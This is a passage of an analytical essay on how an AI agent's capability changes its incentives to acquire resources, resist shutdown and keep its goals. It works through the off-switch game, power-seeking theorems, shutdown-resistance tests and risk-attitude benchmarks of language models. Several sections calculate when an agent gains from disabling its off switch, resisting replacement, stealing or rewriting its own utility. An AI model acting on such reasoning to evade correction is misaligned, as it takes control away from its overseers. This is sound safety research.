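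One condition covers all three cases. Let *F*(*A*, *r*) be any smooth way of turning skill and resources into achievement. Write *F*<sub>A</sub> for what a little more skill adds, *F*<sub>r</sub> for what a little more of the resource adds, and *F*<sub>Ar</sub> for how much skill raises the resource's contribution. The same steps as before show that skill raises the marginal value of resources where:

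*k* < *F* × *F*<sub>Ar</sub> / (*F*<sub>A</sub> × *F*<sub>r</sub>)

Economists call the right-hand side the elasticity of complementarity. It equals 1 when skill multiplies resources and 0 when skill replaces them, and it grows without limit as the combination approaches the factory case. If it is 2, greater skill makes resources more valuable even to an agent with a relative curvature of 1.9.

Help from elsewhere also raises the limit on *k*. Suppose an agent wants malaria cured and other people are already providing three quarters of the progress. If the agent becomes 1% more skilled, total progress rises by only a quarter of a percent, so the value of further progress hardly falls, and the limit on *k* rises from 1 to 4. Chetty finds the same for workers with unearned income, who can have a higher *k* and still work longer when their pay rises. This counts slightly against the idea that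 agents with modest, widely shared goals will be the first to lose interest in resources.

The informal arguments mostly rest on an unstated assumption that one of these cases holds. Bostrom's point that better technology creates new uses for matter is close to the factory case. The shopkeeper who forecasts better and holds less stock is an example of substitution. The same AI system could easily fit both cases, needing fewer paid experts as it learns more while finding more uses for processors. So there may be no single answer for all resources, and a claim about computing power may not hold for money or political influence.

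### When skill in use cancels out

In all of these examples, the agent gives up something other than achievement to get resources. Often it gives up time it could have spent on the job, and then the calculation is much simpler.

Suppose an agent has a project lasting *T* hours. It can start work at once, or spend *s* hours acquiring resources that multiply what it has by *m* and then work for the remaining *T* − *s* hours. If it starts at once it achieves *A* × *r* × *T*. If it acquires the resources first, it achieves *A* × *m* × *r* × (*T* − *s*). Skill and starting resources appear on both sides and cancel, so the acquisition pays when:

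*m* (*T* − *s*) > *T*

or, rearranged, when *T* is more than *ms*/(*m* − 1). If ten hours of acquisition would double its resources, the project has to last more than 20 hours. With a 15-hour project, the agent would work for five hours at double speed and get ten hours' worth done, so it should just get on with it. With a 30-hour project, it would get 40 hours' worth done.

Neither skill in use nor curvature changes the break-even point. A brilliant agent and a mediocre one both break even at 20 hours. So do the pi calculator and an agent that barely cares about further progress, because both prefer more achievement to less. Skill in acquisition does matter. An agent that can double its resources in five hours instead of ten breaks even at ten hours instead of 20. Acquiring more at once has a limited effect. Even if ten hours' effort multiplied resources a thousandfold, the break-even point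 would still be slightly more than ten hours.

In this model, longer projects therefore leave more room for investment, but only if they lengthen relative to the time it takes to acquire resources. If an agent's projects become ten times longer and the resources worth having also take ten times longer to obtain, the agent has no more room for investment than before.

Skill in use matters again when the agent has a fixed job to do instead of a fixed number of hours to work. Suppose a job would take 30 hours with the agent's present resources. If the agent first spends ten hours doubling them, it finishes in 25 hours and saves five. If it then becomes twice as skilled, the job takes 15 hours with its present resources and 17.5 if it doubles them first, so acquiring more no longer saves time. But if the acquisition also takes half as long, the agent can finish in 12.5 hours, and acquiring more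 saves time again. An AI system that improves equally at doing its work and at obtaining resources therefore gains from acquiring them on the same jobs as before.

The results change if the agent can acquire resources repeatedly. Suppose that every ten hours spent on acquisition doubles its resources again. With 100 hours available, another doubling is worthwhile as long as more than 20 hours remain, so the agent would spend the first 80 hours acquiring resources and the last 20 on the project. It would achieve about 51 times as much as if it had started work at once. Real doublings usually get slower, because the easy sources run out and owners start to object, although an agent may also acquire resources faster the more it already has. The result applies only to an agent that has a use for 51 times as much, but it suggests that as projects get longer, they could become dangerous more suddenly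 than the case of a single acquisition implies.

### The curvature of AI systems

We can learn little about AI systems from the model without some idea of their relative curvature, *k*. Since *k* governs attitudes to gambles as well as the effect of skill, we could try to estimate it by offering AI systems gambles. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Rethink Priorities did this with a set of language models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*. In one experiment, they told each model it was playing a choice game and offered it either a sure sum or a coin flip that would pay half or one and a half times a stated average. They varied the sure sum to find where the model switched between the two options, and repeated this for averages from $10 to $10 million.

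Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average payout to avoid a $10 gamble and about 15% to avoid a $10 million one. If relative curvature alone explained these figures, and the models had no other money, *k* would be about 0.4 for the $10 gamble and 1.1 for the $10 million one. Under the same assumptions, *k* rises from roughly 0.75 to 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0 to 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to zero throughout.

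Three of the four frontier models cross the dividing line as the sums get larger, much as the satiable agent does, but there are good reasons not to conclude that they are satiable. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that someone who prefers a sure sum may dislike risk itself or may have no use for the larger amount, and that their tests do not separate the two. They think the models may be reproducing human habits from their training data. The money was also imaginary, so the choices may reflect what a sensible answer looks like more than any goal the models have.

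A different test in the same paper shows how badly the conversion can go wrong. The researchers offered Opus 5 a choice between permission to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14, although the gamble averages 45. If this choice reflected only a preference about quantities, it would imply a very high curvature. But Opus 5 explained that it did not value making decisions alone for its own sake and that review would catch its errors. Such an agent declines autonomy mainly for reasons other than sharply diminishing returns, and those reasons belong with the costs in the economic model, not in *k*. The researchers caution that such explanations may not reflect the real causes of the choice.

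Newer models also tend to be less averse to risk. GPT-4.1 valued a coin flip between 20 tokens and nothing at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at almost exactly its average of 10. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are better at calculating averages and more inclined to base their choices on them. The curvature condition holds an agent's goals fixed, so it does not account for changes in goals between generations. If more capable systems also tend to have a lower *k*, each system's margin could fall as its own skill grows, while its successor's margin is higher. The researchers do not regard the trend as an inevitable result of scale, because Opus 5 remained more averse to risk than the other frontier models.

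Developers may be able to choose the curvature, at least roughly. Forethought recommends training AI systems towards the satiable curve from the tables, with wealth in dollars instead of achievement: *u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). With this function, relative curvature passes 1 at $100. In the paper's main example, such a system would prefer a 51% chance of being paid $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

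Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil this curve in four open models. They wrote short descriptions of a character for whom money and computing power have steeply diminishing value, and trained each model to behave as though the description were always in its context. The two Gemma models nearly matched copies that were given the description, and the preference carried over strongly to choices about GPU hours. The two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions, though their best versions did well when the researchers changed the format. The exact degree of caution was harder to instil, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question set close to the point where the character should be indifferent.

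Suppose the training works perfectly. The curve is over dollars, and what the AI can do with a dollar depends on its skill. Forethought gives the example of an AI that ultimately wants paperclips and can always turn one more unit of resources into one more paperclip, and argues that training it on choices about resources would shape how it values the paperclips themselves. If so, and it later learns to make ten paperclips from every dollar, it will reach the flat part of its curve with a tenth as many dollars. The 0.01 in the formula becomes 0.1, and the payment needed to outbid the universe falls from $394 to about $39.

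But greater skill can also make a system less cooperative. Forethought describes a choice between cooperating for a 51% chance of the $394 payment and trying to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. The original system cooperates, but the more skilled one steals because $10 now buys it most of what it wants. Developers who set the curve at one level of skill would presumably have to check it again at the next.

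### Risk, rivals and mixed goals

The model assumes that an attempt to get resources always succeeds. Suppose instead that the agent doubles its resources with probability *p* and otherwise loses everything. The pi calculator accepts if *p* is above one half, whatever its skill. An agent that values achievement at √*y* needs *p* to be above about 0.71, also whatever its skill. The satiable agent needs:

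*p* > 1 / (1 + e^(−*A*))

That is about 52% at a skill of 0.1, 73% at a skill of 1 and 95% at a skill of 3. Like the easily satisfied system that people offer a share of resources, this agent becomes harder to tempt as it gets better at using resources, unless getting better at acquiring them raises *p* by more.

The model also leaves out rivals. If an agent wants a share of something that others also want, its achievement depends on their skill and resources as well as its own. Suppose two equally skilled competitors have one unit of resources each and divide a prize in proportion to skill times resources. If one doubles its resources, its share rises from a half to two thirds, a gain of 0.167. The gain is the same if both first become ten times more skilled. If only that competitor becomes ten times more skilled, it already has ten elevenths of the prize, and doubling its resources adds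 just 0.043. In this kind of contest, extra resources are worth most to an agent that is roughly level with its rival, even if it values every part of the prize equally. An agent could also take away its rival's resources, and Tarsney notes that seeking power for oneself and disempowering other agents are separate questions.

A mixture of goals does more to undermine the reassuring cases. Suppose the satiable agent also values calculating digits of pi very slightly, at 0.01 per unit of achievement. It can divide its resources freely between the two goals, and doubling them still costs 0.1. At low skill it ignores pi and behaves as before, wanting the extra resources at a skill of 0.12 and losing interest at 2.18. Once it has nearly everything its main goal can offer, it starts to spend what is left over on digits. From a skill of about 4.6, all extra resources go to pi, and the gross margin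 on doubling them is 0.01 × *A*. That margin reaches the cost at a skill of 10, and the agent wants the extra resources at every skill beyond that.

Forethought raises a related worry about paying AI systems in points that only their developers control. A system might learn to care about points and also, less noticeably, about paperclips. Its attitude to paperclips might make it willing to gamble for real resources. In the example above, the minor goal would be very hard to detect at a skill of 1, because the agent gives it no resources. Making that goal ten times weaker would only delay the change until the agent's skill reached 100.

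## What a more capable agent loses by being shut down

An agent that fails to get a second computer can still use its first, but one that stops running has nothing left to work with. Its goal may still advance if people or other machines carry on the work, so the value of survival depends on what happens after the agent stops.

The *survival margin* is how much of its goal an agent expects to be achieved if it continues, minus how much it expects to be achieved if it stops and something else replaces it. Like other gross margins, it doesn't subtract whatever the agent would lose by resisting.

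### Who carries on the work

Suppose an agent achieves one unit of its goal for each unit of skill and values every unit equally. If it has a skill of 10 and nobody else pursues its goal, shutting it down loses 10 units. If its developers replace it with a successor that has the same goal and a skill of 12, the successor achieves 12 units where the agent would have achieved 10. The survival margin is then −2, so the agent should prefer to be replaced.

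Successors may not share the goal completely. If the agent has skill *A*, its successor has skill *B*, and a share *s* of the successor's work counts towards the first agent's goal, then:

survival margin = *A* − *sB*

If the agent has a skill of 10, its successor has a skill of 12, and the share is one half, the margin is 4. The agent therefore has a reason to stay on even though its successor is better at the job.

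If the successor's skill stays at 12, each unit of skill the agent gains adds one to its margin. But developers who can build a better agent can usually build a better successor too. If the successor is always 20% more skilled, the margin is *A*(1 − 1.2*s*), which scales in proportion to the agent's skill. If half of the successor's work counts, doubling the agent's skill from 10 to 20 raises the margin from 4 to 8. If all of it counts, the margin falls from −2 to −4, and the more skilled agent has more to gain by letting the successor replace it. So when the two improve proportionally, greater skill raises the survival margin only if the successor is less skilled or has sufficiently different goals.

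A little evidence fits this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which three leading AI models did not resist shutdown once researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them. But clearer instructions about how to shut down had the same effect, so the models' behavior may have had nothing to do with being replaced.

Satiable goals are less reassuring about shutdown than about resources, because an agent that has all the resources it needs can still lose nearly everything by stopping. In the economic model, the satiable agent with a skill of 3 valued a second unit of resources at only 0.047. If nobody else pursues its goal, the same agent loses 0.95 out of a possible 1 by being shut down before it starts work. With a skill of 0.1, it loses about 0.095.

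The survival margin disappears once a task is finished. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives the example of a chess program whose only goal is to win its game. It has a reason to avoid being turned off during the game, but not after the last move. A more skilled agent finishes sooner. If an agent translates 10 pages an hour, stopping it after an hour leaves 90 pages of a 100-page job undone. At 50 pages an hour, stopping it then leaves only 50, and after two hours a shutdown leaves nothing undone. For a fixed job, greater skill therefore lowers the survival margin at every moment after the start. This doesn't apply to goals that need ongoing upkeep, such as keeping a paperclip safe for a million years.

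### From a margin to resistance

Thorstad discusses a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. It concerns an agent that can try to prevent people from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to press it. Under six conditions, the agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on, and will try to press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects from shutdown.

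The size of the preference doesn't matter in this theorem, because the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button. The size does matter if the agent loses something by resisting. Suppose resisting would cut the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%, but the agent would lose 2 units of value by doing it. With a survival margin of 4, the lower chance of shutdown would be worth 1.6 units, which is less than the loss, so the agent should not resist. With a margin of 8, it would be worth 3.2 units, so the agent should resist.

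Developers could try to remove the survival margin instead. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in a simple grid world to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect more coins, while Cullen's agents choose at random between the two lengths. Thorstad objects that this wastes whatever a longer run would have achieved, and that the loss has no upper limit. The loss would also grow as agents became more skilled. But it is less of a problem if the operator can see when a longer run would be useful and extend it.

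Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's argument is that an agent might prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down if asked. He gives the example of his dog, which picks things up on walks and would rather eat them than not, but drops them when told to. The agent might care about respecting the request, or it might take the request as evidence that staying on would turn out badly.

### The off-switch game

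*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a precise model of the idea that a shutdown is evidence. In the model, a robot wants whatever is best for a particular human but is unsure what that is. It has thought of an act whose value to the human is *U*, which may be negative. The robot can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the act and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

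Suppose the robot thinks *U* is equally likely to be +10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, the same as switching itself off. If the human knows the true value and always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision gives +10 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working, because the human will use it only when the act would do harm.

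In general, writing E for the average over everything the robot considers possible, a reliable overseer makes deferring better than the best alternative by:

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The robot's gain from deferring is never negative, for the same reason that free information never has negative value. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *d*, the gain is *d*/√(2π), or about 0.40*d*. The gain is about 4 when *d* is 10, about 0.4 if the robot learns enough to bring *d* down to 1, and zero if it becomes certain.

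So an agent that knows more gains less from correction. But a more capable agent may also be able to do more. It will then propose acts with more at stake, and its doubts about them may grow in proportion. If *U* becomes ten times larger in every case the robot considers possible, the gain from deferring also becomes ten times larger. Greater power to act can therefore strengthen the reason to defer.

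### When the overseer makes mistakes

A robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly reliable overseer, however confident the robot is, but it may do worse by waiting for an unreliable one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

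The table below uses a simpler model of mistakes than theirs. The overseer decides wrongly with a fixed probability, whatever is at stake, and *d* is 1 throughout.

| Expected value of the proposed act | Gain from deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate above which the robot should not defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.4% |

A robot with no idea whether its act is good should defer to any overseer who is right more than half the time. If the act's expected value is twice the robot's uncertainty about it, the robot should defer only to an overseer who is right more than 99.5% of the time. An agent that gets better at finding and judging good acts will move down the table toward the second case. Its overseer may also make more mistakes as the proposals become harder to understand, which would put adults in a position similar to the toddler's.

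Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is kinder to the overseer. They also prove a more general result for normally distributed beliefs with mean *m*:

gain from deferring = *d*² × *R* − |*m*| × *C*

Here *R* is how much the overseer's chance of approving an act rises, on average, for each extra unit of value, and *C* is the chance that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the overseer's decisions depend on whether the act is good. The second is what it would lose if it were overruled equally often at random. If the robot has no doubt, *d* is 0, and deferring is a mistake if there is any chance that the overseer will wrongly overrule it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for a version in which the human first communicates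 a preference: if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain.

Developers might respond by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. More capable agents will usually have more options, so using added uncertainty to keep them under oversight is likely to reduce their usefulness more.

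In the model, the human is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that with another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. An agent good at learning from old emails or from watching people might expect to find out most of what its overseer knows, which would give it a reason to stay on even before it had learned any of it. Deferring remains better only while the overseer knows something relevant that the agent can't easily learn for itself. That could be a fact about the world, so the off switch can still be useful even if the agent knows human preferences perfectly.

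The most important assumption is that the robot wants what the human wants. The pi calculator could be very unsure which algorithm will give it the most digits and still learn nothing useful from a person reaching for the switch, unless that person is judging algorithms. Thorstad thinks people who expect catastrophic resistance need to defend the assumption that agents will care this little about human preferences, since an agent can fail to do everything people want without ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it leaves open how much an agent's concern for people would weigh against a growing gain from survival.

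### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

When an agent's goal changes, the effect on the old goal is the same as if an equally skilled agent with a different goal had replaced it. If none of the changed agent's work serves the old goal and nobody else takes that goal up, an agent of skill 10 loses 10, the same as if it had shut down. This is the usual argument for including goal preservation among the convergent instrumental goals. Gallow finds a bias towards goal preservation even when an agent's desires are chosen at random.

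Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. An agent that abandons a goal will fail to achieve it, but by then it no longer has the goal. They argue that the agent therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

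A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper gives the best reply, adapting one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. She knows this but doesn't press it. According to the commenter, she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a step she knows is necessary. Irrationality about means is a failure to take them, which can happen well before the project fails.

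Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to get rid of a means she will need on the second day, such as her only brush. They make an exception when that means is the goal itself, because she then no longer has the goal when she fails to achieve it. This exception is hard to justify if we are judging her choice on the first day, when she can foresee that the wall will stay unfinished whether she gets rid of the brush or the goal.

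The dispute also has less bearing on the margin than the paper's title might suggest. Southan says in the same discussion that preserving a goal normally makes success more likely and is usually instrumentally rational. The paper argues only that abandoning the goal is not *irrational*, and it makes no prediction about what agents will do. An agent could therefore have a large margin on keeping its goal without being rationally required to keep it.

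How the agent evaluates its future matters more for predictions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves. A "realistic" agent foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour and judges the results by its present goal. The paper proves that this agent will make only changes that leave it acting just as well by that goal. An "ignorant" agent predicts its future as though the change would not affect its behaviour, so it is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the goal it will have then, so its best option is to adopt a goal that everything satisfies. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility permanently to the maximum. The hedonistic agent uses the bug,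 but the realistic one doesn't, because it would then stop trying to win at chess.

Greater capability doesn't turn one of these agents into another. Better prediction could help an ignorant agent that merely didn't know it could change itself, but an agent can know this and still have a decision rule that ignores it. A more capable hedonistic agent is more likely to find the bug. A more capable realistic agent would lose more by abandoning its goal, because it could have done more to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues note that such an agent will also resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal and try to correct it.

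The hedonistic agent may be no easier to correct. Everitt and colleagues say that once it has rewritten its goal, it might not care whether it keeps running, but in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its maximum score. Its survival margin would then depend on how long it could keep running, and no successor, however skilled, would be a substitute for its own survival.

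## What the power-seeking theorems say about capability

In every example so far, we knew the agent's goal and could calculate what it would gain from more resources or from staying in operation. Several mathematical results, called power-seeking theorems, are meant to apply when we don't know the goal. They are the closest thing we have to a proof of instrumental convergence. Each theorem covers a large set of possible goals in a given situation and shows how many of them would lead a rational agent to gain resources, avoid shutdown or keep its options open.

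Most of the power-seeking theorems show only how many goals favour power, which is a separate question from how much an agent gains from power (its instrumental margin).

### Almost every goal, almost no gain

Suppose a delivery robot can wait for its next job in either of two car parks. The left one has one space and the right one has 999. The robot has a favourite among the 1,000 spaces, but we don't know which. Since 999 of the spaces are on the right, 99.9% of the robot's possible goals favour turning right.

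Now suppose the robot values a successful delivery at 1, and the difference between its best and worst parking spaces at 0.001. No version of the robot gains more than 0.001 by turning right, so none would accept more than about a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing a parcel to do so. If turning right also delays the next delivery, which lowers its value by 0.002, no version will turn right. That small loss cuts the share of goals that favour turning right from 99.9% to zero. Without the delay, adding a million more spaces on the right would bring the share even closer to 100%, but no robot could gain more than 0.001 from them.

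The share is therefore a good guide to behaviour when an AI system gives up nothing to gain power, but otherwise we also need to know the size of the gain.

### Resources from places the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, come closer than most to measuring the gain. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, and its options there depend on the resources it sends. Its score is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally, so anything it does there is for the sake of other regions.

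They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it extracts resources from a region and gives back whatever it borrowed, as a solar panel repays the energy used to make it. Suppose the resources from a cheap lunch would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. They prove that every optimal plan then takes something from the region if the agent is indifferent to it. If the agent does care about the region, the same conclusion holds when:

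best result elsewhere with the region's resources − best result elsewhere without them > Δ*u*

Here Δ*u* is the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states. The left-hand side is the gain before anything is subtracted, so this theorem does compare the size of the gain with something that counts against it.

Suppose an agent can achieve 100 elsewhere with its own resources and 130 with the timber from a forest, and Δ*u* for the forest is 40. The gain of 30 is too small for the theorem to apply. If the agent becomes twice as skilled at using resources and values each additional unit of achievement equally, the figures become 200 and 260. The gain is now 60, so every optimal plan takes something from the forest. With a satiable goal, the gain can shrink instead. An agent that scores 90 out of 100 without the timber and 97 with it might, after becoming more skilled,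 score 99 and 99.5. Its gain falls from 7 to 0.5, so if Δ*u* is 5, the theorem applies to the less skilled agent but not to the more skilled one. The curvature condition from the economic model therefore matters as much as before.

An agent's skill at acquiring resources affects which plans count as cheap lunches, since a desert offers little energy to an agent that can't build solar panels. But the model leaves out most of what makes acquiring resources hard in practice, because it assumes that the results of actions are certain and that the agent knows them all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and that we may learn little from the model about the plans a limited system would find.

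The prediction that an agent will take something is also weak, because any action that brings in new resources counts, including picking up a fallen branch or buying timber from the owner. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show an agent stripping a region in a toy universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. Burning a bit gives the agent one unit of energy, changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. This happens because burning involves no risk or effort and the last 1 is worth as much to the agent as the first, whereas an agent content with fifty 1s would stop when it had them.

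"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" argues that an agent would trade with humans only as long as trade brought in more than force would, and that it is reasonable to assume trade only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. This implies that capability matters, but the argument comes from the paper's discussion of its model and not from its theorems, which don't distinguish buying from stealing.

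### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents with rewards. An agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. The agent values a reward one step away at γ times the same reward now.

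They define the power of a state as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the total discounted reward from the best possible behaviour starting in state *s*. *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

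This definition does measure the size of a gain. Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. With *n* states to choose from, its power is *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from one option to two adds 0.17, but going from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.0001. An agent that already has many options therefore gains very little, on average, from one more.

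The paper's main theorems, however, are about the share of goals that favour each option, and they rely on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left plus some extra possibilities. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards between the matching states produces one that makes right better. Every goal that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many of the rearranged versions of a goal favour right as favour left. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state, while staying on usually gives access to many others. Turner and colleagues conclude that most goals favour avoiding shutdown when the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.

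In Turner and colleagues' model, a state can offer more power even though going there is the better choice for only a minority of goals. In one example, an agent can go to a state that leads to three final places, or directly to a state that leads to only two of the three. The first state has more power, at 3/4 against 2/3. But going there is better for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for any agent whose favourite is one of the two shared places. Turner and colleagues explain that their power measure reflects the mean value over goals, while the share of goals behaves more like a median.

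A longer horizon, meaning a discount factor γ closer to 1, raises the stakes mainly for changes that are hard to reverse. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its next reward, so if rewards are random it is equally likely to prefer either side. As γ approaches 1, the places where the agent can stay indefinitely matter more, and it tends to prefer the side with more of them. But a higher γ also reduces the value of advantages that are easy to regain. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in both directions, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. That is 10% of the range at γ = 0.9 and 0.1% at γ = 0.999. A patient agent would therefore have little reason to resist lending out a computer it could recall at any moment, but a lot of reason to resist losing it permanently.

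### Power for an agent that makes mistakes

The theorems assume perfect behaviour, so they don't compare a skilled agent with a less skilled one. An appendix to the same paper drops that assumption and measures power by the best policy the agent knows.

In the example there, an agent starts in a hall with two rooms. The left room leads to two final places, both easy to find. The right room leads to three, one easy to find and two that the agent can reach only by choosing one particular action out of a very large number. Rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1. A beginner acts at random and averages 1/2. An intermediate agent, which has found the three easy places, averages 3/4, and an expert, which has found all five, averages 5/6. Permanent shutdown averages 1/2 for all of them, so the average gain from staying on is 0 for the beginner, 0.25 for the intermediate agent and 0.33 for the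 expert.

Greater capability clearly increases the gain in this example, although the second improvement adds much less than the first. The gain grows because skill here means knowing how to reach more places. If the agent instead became more skilled by getting more reward out of *every* place, including the one where it ends up after shutdown, its relative gains would stay the same.

Skill also changes which room gives an agent more power. The intermediate agent would average 2/3 from the left room and 1/2 from the right, where it knows only one destination. The expert would average 2/3 from the left and 3/4 from the right. Someone who watched the intermediate agent ignore the right room could easily make the mistake of thinking the room would be useless to the agent's successor.

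### Counting the ways to redirect an agent

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require perfect behaviour. In one example, the video game character Pac-Man dies if he goes left and can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four.

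The general version covers any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as a training process that takes a reward function and produces an agent. Suppose we can convert each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes into *n* different settings that lead to the larger set, and no two conversions produce the same setting. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set. A procedure with this property is called retargetable. When an agent chooses outcomes by their value, *n* generally grows with the number of outcomes in the larger set. Ignoring ties, the share of settings that lead to the larger set is at least 67% when *n* is 2, 90% when it is 9 and 99.9% when it is 999.

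None of these percentages depends on how much the agent gains. If we replace Pac-Man's values of 10, 5 and 0 with 10, 9.999 and 9.998, four of the six assignments still favour survival.

An agent can't choose an outcome it is unable to reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult adventure game. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward for later rooms can make it leave. A better algorithm that can explore three more rooms might find a sword there, as well as the key in the first room. It will leave if the sword is worth more than the key, so swapping their values changes its decision. An algorithm that explores the whole level would find still more outcomes that could be worth leaving for. The share of goals that lead the agent out of the room therefore starts at zero and rises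 as training improves.

They expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable in general, though they flag this as speculation. This is plausible, since a useful training method has to be able to produce agents for many different tasks. But retargetability also weakens the inference from the count to any particular system. When training responds reliably to the choice of reward, the developers' choice largely determines what the agent does, and developers don't choose rewards at random. The count is most informative when training can produce agents that reach many outcomes but developers have little control over which one.

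### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address part of this problem. They consider only goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end are both such goals, but they lead to different behaviour if somebody moves the coin.

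Now suppose the agent can't get back to any state it saw in training. Its behaviour in training doesn't constrain how it values the new states, so we can swap their rewards and the goal will still fit that behaviour. One of the new states is shutdown, which the agent can visit only once, while it can return to some of the others repeatedly. If the shutdown state has a high enough reward, the agent will shut down. But if we swap that reward with the reward of a state it can revisit often enough, the agent will prefer to stay on. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

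A state counts towards *n* if the agent's expected visits to it total more than one after discounting, so *n* depends on the discount factor γ. If the agent can stay in a state once it arrives, the state counts when γ is above about 0.82 for a state ten steps away, or about 0.97 for one a hundred steps away. A more patient agent, with a higher γ, therefore has more reasons to stay on, and the share rises. If a more skilled agent could reach the distant state in fewer steps, that state would count at a lower γ, although Krakovna and Kramar don't make that comparison.

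Several of the assumptions favour survival. Rewards are never negative, so an agent that stays on can't accumulate penalties, and an agent that shuts down collects the shutdown reward only once. The most questionable assumption is that training picks at random from all the goals compatible with it. In practice, an agent that learned to avoid damaging furniture in a thousand rooms will probably avoid it in the next one too, even though a goal of smashing furniture only in new rooms would fit its training equally well.

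### What rearranged goals tell us about real ones

Thorstad makes this objection to all the symmetry arguments. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would describe someone who prefers to rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her multiplies the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent system with imperfect but decent training would be in a similar position. If so, greater capability could make the dangerous rearrangements less likely, because the system would be better at learning what people value.

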